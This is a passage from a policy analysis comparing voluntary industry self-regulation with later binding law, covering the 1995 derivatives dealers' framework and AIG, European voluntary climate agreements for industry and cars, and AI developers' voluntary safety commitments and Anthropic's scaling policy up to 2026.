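Eight securities firms had made their own proposal in April, after the first of these bills and six weeks before the GAO's recommendation. Through the Securities Industry Association, they offered to send regulators regular reports on their risks, develop guidelines for protecting customers, and work out capital standards based on their own risk models. They argued that a voluntary structure would be more efficient than the alternatives. In August, six large firms formed the Derivatives Policy Group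 to develop a framework with the SEC.

None of the six bills passed, but new losses kept the subject in the news. Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy in December 1994 after losing an estimated $1.7 billion on risky investments, and the British bank Barings failed in February 1995 after one employee lost over $1 billion on futures and options. The Derivatives Policy Group announced its framework on 9 March. The firms hoped to head off a crackdown by Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995). Maxwell and colleagues quote a similar newspaper report on the first page of their paper as an example of the behaviour they model.

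### What the six firms promised

The framework covered internal controls, reports to regulators, estimates of possible losses, and dealings with customers. Every quarter, the firms would send the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, a report of their 20 largest exposures. The reports did not name the customers, though regulators could ask for names. A CFTC official told the GAO that anonymous reports might not be useful in a crisis, when it could be hard to reach firms quickly.

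Each firm also used its own computer model to estimate the weekly loss it should exceed only once in a hundred weeks. Bank regulators multiplied a similar estimate to set the minimum capital a bank must hold, but the six firms rejected a multiplier. Outside auditors reviewed the models each year but gave no opinion on them, because there was no agreed standard for judging them.

The framework had no provision for dealing with a firm that broke it. The SEC and CFTC had no explicit authority to examine the affiliates routinely, order changes or make them hold more capital. Officials at both agencies told the GAO that the firms had reason to comply because the agencies oversaw the parent firms and the firms were concerned for their reputations. By August 1996 the agencies had received all the reports due from the five reporting firms. The sixth, CS First Boston, did not report because the Bank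 of England regulated its affiliate.

Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Edward Markey, thought the reports were probably the best part of the framework and the section on customers the worst. In a letter to the SEC (House Committee on Commerce, 1995), they pointed out that the firms agreed in one passage to give new customers a written statement of the risks, but wrote in another only that a firm "should consider" doing so. Another guideline asked a firm to "make a good faith effort" to perform certain calculations for customers accurately, and they asked when a firm would ever want to perform them inaccurately.

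The framework covered more than 90 percent of American securities firms' derivatives business. But banks were much larger dealers, according to the GAO's figures for the 15 major firms.

| Dealers | Share of the 15 firms' notional volume, 1995 | Oversight of their derivatives dealing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven banks | 67% | Compulsory capital rules, reports and examinations |
| Five securities firms | 29% | Some compulsory reporting, supplemented by the voluntary framework |
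| Three insurance companies | 4% | Minimal reporting for dealing affiliates, with no capital rules or examinations |

The three insurance companies, including American International Group (AIG), had the smallest share, but their volume had grown fivefold in five years, faster than the banks' or the securities firms'.

### Brooksley Born's questions

The CFTC exempted many swaps from most of its rules in January 1993. Brooksley Born, who became its chair in 1996, wanted to review that decision because the market had since grown and changed. On 7 May 1998 the agency issued a concept release, a request for public comment before any proposed rule. The release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (CFTC, 1998), asked 75 questions, including whether dealers should have to register, hold minimum capital, keep records or report their positions.

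Several questions concerned clearing houses, which can stand between the two parties to a contract and pay one if the other defaults. The 1993 exemption did not cover swaps cleared this way, and the CFTC was considering how to allow them.

The release was cautious. The CFTC wrote that it had no preconceived result in mind, that capital requirements might be unnecessary, and that any new restrictions would not be retroactive. It also asked how effective self-regulation by the Derivatives Policy Group and other industry bodies had been, and whether such efforts could make government rules unnecessary. Barbara Holum, one of the four commissioners, dissented because she thought the questions covered areas of regulation that might not suit this market.

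Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt objected the same day. Their *Joint Statement* (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned the extent of the CFTC's authority. In June they asked Congress to temporarily bar the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps while the four agencies studied the market together. In *The Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998), Born told a Senate committee that the ban would stop the CFTC from acting in an emergency. But in late July she agreed not to propose any rules until Congress reconvened the following year.

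In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, came close to collapse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its creditors together, and 14 banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. In October Congress still passed a spending act that barred the Commodity Futures Trading Commission from issuing new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999.

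Born left office in mid-1999. That November the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, unanimously recommended excluding most over-the-counter financial derivatives from the commodities law, though it favoured supervising clearing houses.

### The case for letting large traders check each other

The Working Group's recommendation rested largely on the view that the large firms using these contracts already protected themselves. A bank that signs a swap loses money if the other party fails, so it has a reason to check that party's finances, limit what the party can owe it and ask for collateral. Unlike a small investor, it also has the staff to do this. By this reasoning, public rules would add costs without making these firms safer.

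In his 1998 *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry*, Lawrence Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, said that the parties to over-the-counter derivatives were largely sophisticated institutions that appeared "eminently capable of protecting themselves from fraud and counterparty insolvencies". He added that most of them already faced some regulation under banking and securities laws, and that those who wanted more should have to justify it. The Working Group also concluded that sophisticated parties did not need the same protections as small investors, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*.

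The argument is strongest for the ordinary risks of a single contract. A firm that loses its own money through carelessness has a good reason to be more careful, and it probably knows more about its contracts than an official does. But fraud was already a problem for this argument in 1998. The CFTC's release cites a GAO study of 360 substantial losses by derivatives users, 58 percent of which involved concerns about how the dealer had sold the product. About half the users surveyed believed the dealer had a duty to look after their interests in at least some deals, whereas dealers' guidelines treated each side as responsible for itself. Even an experienced finance department may wrongly assume that the dealer is looking after its interests.

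A counterparty's insolvency is harder for traders to guard against, because it depends on contracts they can't see. Suppose ten banks each buy $5 billion of protection from an insurer with $20 billion of capital. Each bank can reasonably conclude that the insurer can pay it $5 billion. But if one event triggers all ten contracts, the insurer owes $50 billion. Long-Term Capital Management's creditors were among the most sophisticated firms in finance, yet they let it build up its positions without a clear view of their total size.

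Even a bank that could see every contract might ask for too little collateral, because it would bear only part of the damage if the other party failed. Suppose demanding collateral would cost a bank $3 million a year in less favourable terms, but would reduce its own expected losses by $2 million and those of other firms and the public by $10 million. The bank would do without the collateral, even though it would prevent $12 million a year in expected losses. The bank would have even less reason to demand collateral if it expected the government to rescue the other party.

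The Derivatives Policy Group's framework did little about this problem. Regulators could look for large exposures common to several firms' reports, but those reports did not cover most of the market, and the firms had not promised to hold more capital against the risks they found.

### Why Congress left the market alone

President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on 21 December 2000, as part of a large spending bill. The act removed most over-the-counter financial derivatives between large parties from the CFTC's authority. It also barred the SEC from making firms register swaps based on securities, though the SEC could still pursue fraud involving them. It preempted state gambling laws for the contracts it covered. After that, a CFTC chair who shared Born's concerns would need a new act of Congress to regulate most of this market.

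The voluntary framework was one of the arguments against her. In his July 1998 testimony, *The Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments*, Levitt told senators that nothing since 1995, when the SEC and CFTC worked on the framework, justified a vast new regulatory scheme. Since he was one of the three officials who asked Congress for the freeze, the framework probably had some influence. But most of his testimony concerned the CFTC's legal authority, and Summers, who argued at greater length for leaving the market alone, didn't mention the framework.

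The 1994 bills expired with the old Congress before the six firms announced the framework, so it is a poor explanation for their failure. The firms' earlier offer may have made legislation seem less urgent, and Levitt said at the launch that he had resisted seeking a "legislative fix", partly because he would not know what to ask for. But the Republicans had also won control of the House in November 1994. Dingell was a committee chairman when he wrote to Levitt about unregulated dealers that August, but by the following March he was the committee's senior minority member. Four more bills had not made it past committee by July 1996.

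The insurance companies had not joined the framework, and Congress did not regulate their dealing affiliates either. This suggests that dealers did not need a code to escape a law. The comparison is imperfect, however, because some of the bills would have covered all dealers together, so the securities firms' code could have protected the insurers too.

Dealers' desire for legal certainty explains more. Commodities law generally prohibited trading futures off an exchange. If a court had ruled that a swap was a future, the party losing money on it might have been able to refuse to pay. The CFTC lacked the power to remove this risk with an exemption for swaps based on certain securities. When the agency asked how it should regulate swaps, it seemed to critics to be implying that swaps were futures. Dealers wanted Congress to settle the matter, and would have wanted this even without a code.

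But Congress could have made swaps enforceable and regulated the dealers in the same act, so legal certainty, though a good reason to pass a law, was a poor reason to leave out oversight. Lobbying helps explain the omission. In 1998 a U.S. Treasury official told Congress that the department had negotiated compromise wording with industry participants who wanted a somewhat broader bill. Nine trade groups later endorsed the Working Group's recommendations.

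Officials also feared that the business would move to London. Summers testified that some dealing had begun to shift abroad and that a software company was said to have chosen Britain for its derivatives product. He called some of this evidence anecdotal, and much of it came from market participants, who had an interest in making the threat sound serious. Whether or not it was exaggerated, the fear gave Congress a reason to avoid new rules, however good or bad any voluntary code was.

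Rivalry between agencies also mattered. According to InvestmentNews, James Leach, the Republican chairman of the House Banking Committee, complained that the CFTC had less expertise in financial markets than the three bodies that opposed it. Given these obstacles to Born's efforts, the market would probably have escaped regulation even without the framework. The framework's most likely effect was to give officials who opposed new rules an alternative to point to.

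### AIG and losses that fell on others

The over-the-counter market grew rapidly after the act. The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, put the market's notional value at about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 and more than $670 trillion in mid-2008. Over the same period, the cost of replacing the contracts rose from about $3 trillion to $20 trillion. The act didn't necessarily cause this growth, since the market had already been expanding quickly for years.

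AIG's losses came from credit default swaps. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults. By the end of 2007, AIG's financial products subsidiary had sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt, including nearly $80 billion of complex securities, many of them backed by risky mortgages. Because AIG had an excellent credit rating, buyers generally did not ask for collateral at the start, but many contracts required AIG to post it later if its rating or the value of the securities fell.

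Banks that had bought credit protection from AIG demanded collateral, so they were monitoring the company much as they should under the self-policing argument. But they had let the exposure build up first, and their combined demands were more than AIG could pay, so each bank's effort to protect itself made AIG's failure more likely.

On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Public money helped pay many of the banks in full on their contracts with AIG. The government eventually recovered its money with a profit, but neither AIG nor its customers had paid taxpayers for taking on the risk.

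The federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for supervising the whole AIG group because AIG owned a savings bank, but it failed to prevent the build-up of derivatives risk. A law that gave another agency the same job might have done no better. To protect the public, a law would have had to make AIG hold more capital or post collateral from the beginning.

Nobody knows whether Born's inquiry would have led to such a rule. The market for credit default swaps was small in 1998, and her agency had suggested that capital requirements might be unnecessary. Dealers would probably have challenged its authority in court. A requirement to use clearing houses would not have covered many of AIG's contracts, which were too unusual for them to handle. The freeze and the 2000 act ended an inquiry that might have produced better rules, but we cannot conclude that they stopped a rule that would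 have saved AIG.

### Voluntary supervision of the investment banks

In 1994 the securities firms asked for capital standards based on their own risk models. Four years later Levitt described an optional SEC scheme for derivatives dealers as a laboratory for testing such models before the agency used them more widely. In 2004 the SEC offered a larger voluntary programme to the biggest investment banks. A firm that joined let the SEC supervise its whole group, including affiliates otherwise outside the agency's authority. In return, its main securities business could use the firm's own models to calculate how much capital it had to hold.

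The firms also had a legal reason to volunteer. The European Union was beginning to require group-wide supervision of financial companies, and joining the SEC's programme helped American firms comply. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. All five had been among the eight firms behind the 1994 letter.

By late September 2008, Bear Stearns had been forced into a sale, Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme. He said the previous six months had made it clear that voluntary regulation does not work, and that the programme was flawed from the beginning because firms could choose whether to take part.

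None of the five investment banks left the SEC's voluntary supervision programme before the crisis, so their freedom to leave explains little of what went wrong. Bear Stearns still met the programme's capital requirement when it ran out of cash in March 2008, so making that requirement compulsory would not have prevented the shortage. The voluntary arrangement may have done more harm earlier, if the SEC asked less of the banks because it needed them to join.

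Greenspan reconsidered part of the self-policing argument in testimony to a House committee on 23 October 2008. He said he was in shocked disbelief that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders. When asked whether he had been wrong about derivatives, he said he had been partly wrong, because credit default swaps had serious problems, but he maintained that most other derivatives were working well.

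### The derivatives market's part in the crisis

Economists have disagreed about how much of the crisis to attribute to derivatives. Most of the market consisted of interest rate contracts, which caused comparatively little trouble, and banks also lost heavily on mortgages and securities they owned outright. Even AIG had losses outside derivatives, because its insurance companies had lent out securities and invested much of the cash they received in mortgage-backed assets.

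René Stulz, an economist at Ohio State University, concluded in 2010 that credit default swaps had not caused the crisis and that the market for them had worked well during much of the crisis's first year. Dealers also settled the swaps on Lehman's debt after its bankruptcy without a further collapse. In 2011, however, the majority of the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, partly because credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities and partly because one firm's failure threatened many others.

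These positions overlap more than they seem to. The mortgage losses would have been severe without derivatives, but AIG's unsecured promises exposed banks across the world to those losses and led the government to step in. This shows a weakness in self-policing, even if other causes account for most of the recession that followed.

### Another promise, then a law

In June 2009, after the Treasury had called for legislation, dealers and other market participants again wrote to regulators with a voluntary plan. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and others promised changes to risk management and new databases to record trades that did not go through a clearing house, according to Hamilton (2009).

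This promise did not prevent legislation, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Title VII requires swap dealers to register, meet capital standards and, for many swaps outside clearing houses, exchange collateral. It also requires firms to clear many standard swaps through clearing houses and report their trades to databases, so part of what the dealers had offered became a legal duty. The CFTC received authority over most of the market, and the SEC over swaps based on single securities or narrow groups of them. Companies outside finance can generally avoid the clearing requirement when they use swaps to reduce business risks.

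## European industry's voluntary climate agreements, 1995 to 2009

In the early 1990s the German government and the largest industrial energy users discussed a voluntary agreement to cut carbon dioxide emissions. The talks stalled in 1992. In December 1994, with an international climate conference due in Berlin the following April, the government threatened a tax on carbon and energy and an ordinance on the use of waste heat. Fifteen industry associations published a joint declaration in March 1995.

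German industry associations promised to cut emissions by "up to 20%" between 1987 and 2005, so even a very small cut would have kept the promise. All but one association promised only to emit less per unit of output, which meant their total emissions could still rise if production grew. According to the European Environment Agency's case study *Declaration by German Industry and Trade on Global Warming Prevention*, the declaration contained no monitoring, no penalties and no target for any single company. After public criticism, the associations revised it in 1996, promising a flat 20% cut from 1990 levels and accepting an outside institute to verify the figures. Most of them made their targets conditional on the government not introducing the proposed tax or ordinance, and the government shelved both.

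Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that industry had reached most of its commitments for 2005 by 1994 or 1995, before it signed the 1996 version of the declaration. German unification contributed to these early cuts. In the east, for example, the potash industry's emissions fell by 79 percent between 1987 and 1994, while its capacity fell by 43 percent.

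Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, compared the cement industry's promise with its past record. Between 1974 and 1995, the fuel needed to make a kilogram of cement fell by about 0.6 percent a year. If that trend had continued, fuel use would have reached about 2,780 kilojoules per kilogram in 2005, slightly below the 2,800 the industry had promised. The industry had therefore promised little, but the promise may still have had an effect, because the trend might have slowed without it. Cement was the only industry with enough earlier data for this comparison.

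The declaration did not prevent an energy tax for long. A new coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed one in its first year in office, according to AICGS (2011), a research institute on Germany, and phased it in from 1999 to 2003. The declaration may not explain the earlier delay either. The European Environment Agency thought a new tax very unlikely anyway, because Germans were already paying a special tax for unification. Industry nevertheless made a similar agreement in November 2000, promising a 28 percent cut by 2005. In return, the government agreed to postpone regulation and take industry's contribution into account in the energy tax, according to the IEA's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts* (2017).

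### What the carmakers promised

The European agreement on cars had a definite target and was backed by an explicit threat. In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km). The Council, where national ministers meet, decided in June 1996 that the average should fall to 120 g/km by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. It wanted most of the cut to come from an agreement with the industry. The European Parliament objected in principle to an agreement and called for binding limits and a more ambitious goal.

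In June 1998, at Parliament's request, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it would consider binding legislation if its talks with the carmakers failed. A month later the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) offered a promise that its members' new cars would average 140 g/km of CO2 by 2008, about 25 percent less than in 1995. The Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) contains the text. The promised cut would close about 70 percent of the gap between 186 and 120 g/km, and the Commission hoped that taxes and fuel-economy labels would close the rest. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same average by 2009.

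The association assumed that its commitment was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for any new rules on fuel consumption or CO2. It also attached conditions, including the availability of cleaner fuel and equivalent efforts by foreign competitors. Its eleven member companies agreed to "make every endeavour" to reach the joint target, but none accepted an individual target. Official reports would omit individual companies' results, supposedly to avoid distorting competition.

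In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission said it intended to propose a law if the carmakers missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, unless the cause was outside their control. Economists who model bargaining under a threat usually treat the threat as a probability, but here the Commission had published the conditions for carrying it out.

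### The yearly averages

The figures below cover new cars in the fifteen countries that were EU members before 2004, except that the 2008 average for ACEA also includes newer member states. The figures up to 2007 come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009), and those for 2008 come from its *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

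| Year | All new cars (g/km) | ACEA members' new cars (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | 185 |
| 1996 | 184 | 183 |
| 1997 | 182 | 180 |
| 1998 | 180 | 178 |
| 1999 | 176 | 174 |
| 2000 | 172 | 169 |
| 2001 | 167 | 165 |
| 2002 | 166 | 165 |
| 2003 | 164 | 163 |
| 2004 | 163 | 161 |
| 2005 | 161 | 160 |
| 2006 | 160 | 160 |
| 2007 | 158 | 157 |
| 2008 | 153 | 153 |

The figures for 2001 to 2007 include a 0.7 percent correction for a change in the test. With the same correction, the 2008 averages would be about 152 grams of CO2 per kilometre. ACEA's members therefore made a little under three-quarters of the cut they had promised. If each of the 11.5 million cars they sold in 2008 is driven 200,000 kilometres in its lifetime, the shortfall adds about 30 million tonnes of CO2 from that year's sales.

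The agreement's 2003 checkpoint was so easy to meet that it gave little warning. ACEA had suggested a range of 165 to 170 g/km for that year while insisting that this was not "a commitment of any sort". The range required a cut of only 15 to 20 grams in the first eight years and left 25 to 30 grams for the last five. ACEA argued, plausibly, that new technology takes time to reach the market. Its members beat the range in 2003 with an average of 163 g/km, so the European Commission had no clear ground for proposing a law. In its report on the 2004 figures, the Commission called the rising annual cuts needed to reach the final target "a cause of concern". The average fell by only 6 grams from 2003 to 2007.

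Carmakers improved their engines, but they also built heavier cars. The average new car was about 18 percent heavier in 2007 than in 1995, after adjusting for a change in how the authorities recorded weight, and moving the extra weight used up part of the improvement. Buyers also switched to diesel, which rose from 24 to 56 percent of ACEA members' sales. Holding the shares at their 1995 levels suggests that the switch accounts for only about 3 grams of the fall, though this may understate its effect if buyers of large cars were the most likely to switch.

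### Why a shared target invites free-riding

A shared target gives each company a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose ten carmakers of equal size each average 150 g/km and jointly promise 140. Cutting 10 grams costs a company €200 million. If they all ignore the promise, a law will certainly follow and cost each of them €300 million, so they would all do better by keeping the promise.

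But if one company does nothing while the other nine comply, the joint average is 141. Officials may well overlook such a small miss. If the miss raises the chance of a law from zero to 20 percent, doing nothing costs the company an expected €60 million and saves it €200 million. If every company makes the same calculation and does nothing, the average stays at 150, the law passes and each pays €300 million. A single company can't prevent this by complying, since that would only bring the average down to 149.

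If each company had its own target of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre and were fined €30 million for every gram above it, a company that did nothing and stayed 10 grams over would pay €300 million. Meeting the target would cost only €200 million, so the company would meet it whatever the others did.

Real carmakers differ more than these ten, which can make a shared target even less effective. Böhringer and Frondel point out that in an industry-wide pledge, companies that are already clean may save the others from regulation. They add that bad publicity does little to discipline any one company when it falls on the whole industry. The carmakers' agreement made this problem worse by keeping each company's results out of official reports.

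Even the joint results came out slowly. In September 2007 the Commission had still not published the averages for 2005 or 2006. Transport & Environment (2007), a campaign group, calculated them from the official database, which it obtained under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission's own report on those years appeared in January 2009, after the agreement's target year had ended.

### A target for each manufacturer

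In February 2007, before the 2008 results were available, the Commission concluded that carmakers had made progress towards 140 g/km but that the EU would not reach 120 g/km by 2012 without further measures. It proposed a law that December. According to Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), it was already quite clear by 2006 that the carmakers would miss their target, and recognition of this prompted the binding limits.

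The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 g/km of CO2 for new cars, to be reached through better vehicle technology. Other measures, such as biofuels, were supposed to provide a further cut of 10 g/km. It also set a target of 95 g/km from 2020. Each manufacturer got its own target, with looser ones for those that sold heavier cars. A manufacturer could average emissions across its models, or pool with others to meet a combined target.

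From 2012, a manufacturer whose new cars exceeded its emissions target had to pay an "excess emissions premium", in effect a fine that rose with the size of the excess. The target applied to 75 percent of a manufacturer's new cars in 2013, 80 percent in 2014 and all of them from 2015, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. The Commission also had to publish each manufacturer's performance, which had been kept out of reports under the voluntary agreement.

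### Faster cuts, at least in the laboratory

Average CO2 emissions from all new cars fell by about 2.3 g/km, or 1.4 percent, a year between 1995 and 2007. They fell from 145.7 g/km in 2009, the year the regulation passed, to 123.4 in 2014, according to Autocar Professional's *Europe sees CO2 emissions from cars drop 34% in last 20 years* (2015). That is about 4.5 g/km, or 3.3 percent, a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. Autocar Professional nonetheless credits the industry's long-term efforts, sustained "both with and without legislation".

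The regulation doesn't explain the whole decline. The average fell by about 5 grams in 2008 and 8 grams in 2009, before any manufacturer could be fined. Carmakers may have been preparing for the new law, but Transport & Environment also points to record oil prices and to new CO2-based car taxes in several countries. The national figures for 2008 support the second explanation. The average fell by 14 grams in Finland and 9 in France but by less than 5 in Germany, and a law that applied equally to all three can't easily explain the difference.

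All these figures come from laboratory tests, and cars emit more on the road. A change in the test can also alter the figures by itself. According to ACEA's commitment, the procedure introduced in the 1990s raised measured emissions by 9 percent while real emissions stayed the same. A limit on laboratory emissions also gives manufacturers a reason to design cars that do well in the test, and the gap between test and road emissions widened over these years.

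Even a moderate widening of the gap between test and road emissions could cancel out the measured improvement. Suppose that cars emitted 10 percent more on the road than in the test in 2009, and 30 percent more in 2014. Average road emissions would then have been about 160 g/km in both years. These percentages are invented, but they show why we can't tell from the official figures how much the regulation achieved. The same problem affects the figures from the voluntary period, though a company without a target of its own had less to gain from a low test result.

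### A lost decade or a useful trial

Parliament called for binding limits in 1997, but they first applied in 2012. Only the Commission could propose them, and it had said in writing that it would not do so while the carmakers made enough progress. This is strong evidence that the agreement delayed a law. If the talks had failed in 1998, the Commission had proposed a law a year later, and that law had moved at the pace of the eventual regulation, the limits would have covered every new car by about 2007 instead of 2015.

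However, nobody had drafted a law in 1998, and the Commission had promised only to consider one. A law would have needed the consent of the ministers, who preferred an agreement. Without the agreement, Europe might have argued for several years and ended up with neither a law nor the 15 percent cut that carmakers made by 2007.

The view that the agreement laid the groundwork for the regulation rests partly on the regulation's preamble. It describes the law as building on "a well-established process of measuring and monitoring" emissions, and explains that some provisions follow the approach of the voluntary commitments. Lawmakers in 2009 had more than a decade of average emissions figures and knew which manufacturers would struggle. They had also seen a shared target fail, and they gave each manufacturer its own target.

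But the carmakers supplied less of this groundwork than it seems. The official test and the goal of 120 g/km both predated their promise. Industry associations provided the early data, but national authorities supplied the official figures from 2002 onwards under a binding EU decision of 2000. The EU could have required the same monitoring while it negotiated a law, so it didn't need to postpone the limits to get the data. The delay therefore matters more than the groundwork, although its length depends on how soon ministers would have accepted a law. The eventual limit was 130 g/km, and it took full effect five years after the latest date by which ministers had wanted 120.

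## AI developers' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight safety promises to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Each company promised to have people attack its models before release to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming, and to share information about risks with other companies and governments. It also promised to protect its model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run the model, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to publish reports on what its models could and could not do. The other promises concerned labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

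The White House voluntary commitments of 2023 were three pages long and often vague. For example, companies committed "generally" to protecting children, without specifying how. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose models stayed behind OpenAI's GPT-4 had promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

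The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. They evidently thought a law was possible, but in the United States they faced nothing as definite as the FCC's draft rule on phone bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 2023 as a time when many policymakers treated safety as a priority. OpenAI itself was asking for a licensing system for powerful models, and the European Union was rewriting its AI Act to cover such models.

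Sixteen companies signed the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Leading developers that had no safety framework were to publish one before the next summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That summit took place in February 2025. The number of signatories has since grown to 20, but CSIS ranks the Seoul commitments among the least demanding of the nine sets of rules and proposals it compared.

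### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had similar frameworks by March 2026.

A safety framework deals with dangers that may not exist yet. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, called a threshold, and the safeguards such a model would need. It then tests each new model to see how close it comes to the threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, or the company can no longer show that it hasn't, the safeguards should be in place before release.

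One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. If someone asks how to make a virus more infectious, a classifier can block the exchange, though a trusted laboratory can get an exemption. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes the model's weights harder to steal.

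Anthropic turned on these safeguards in May 2025 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. By then it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but it hadn't established that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after supporting a large randomized trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and notes that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

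Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have changed what the company did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy and later joined Anthropic to work on its own, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something like it, the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons. He says that many teams had to cooperate, and a published goal made it difficult for any of them to put the work off. Karnofsky is not a neutral source, but he also criticizes much of the old policy, including how it directed effort on computer security. He isn't sure that preventing misuse for weapons was worth all the attention it got.

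### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for 16 companies, based on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered each question separately for each company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

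The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The weakest area was model weight security, where companies averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

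A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well without saying so, perhaps because describing its security would help attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for every question in this area, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point. Some of the companies that scored zero also largely don't develop models and may have had few weights to protect.

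The scores can also overstate companies' performance. The highest-scoring area was the labelling of AI-made images and sound, with an average of 92 percent, but half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically. Without that area, the overall average would be below 50 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of child abuse.

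The scores don't distinguish what companies did because of the promises from what they would have done anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The members may be more careful, or they may have more staff to write documents. The FTC could check video game retailers by sending children to buy games and counting the sales, but nobody outside an AI company can make a comparable check on how well it secures its model weights.

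Later assessments have mostly compared the contents of frameworks, not whether companies follow them. But the published counts suggest that some companies did not comply with the Seoul commitments. If 20 companies signed and only 12 companies anywhere had a framework in March 2026, at least eight signatories had none a year after the deadline. The two counts may use different definitions, though, and some signatories may not have considered themselves leading developers.

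At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's testing institute this access by late April 2024. By mid-2026, the institute's American counterpart had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but these are also voluntary.

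### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's first policy made an unusually strong promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage stating that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models improve faster than its safety measures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained this promise.

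| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards for a more dangerous model are not ready | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses an escape clause | Anthropic promises to delay only in two narrow situations |
| Protecting weights from the most capable governments' hackers | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards against weapons misuse | Required | Still required |
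| Regular publications | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations, both involving models that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. It would delay such a model if it had a clear lead over its competitors, but only while it believed the lead was significant. It would also delay if every close competitor could show strong safety measures and its own were worse.

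Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

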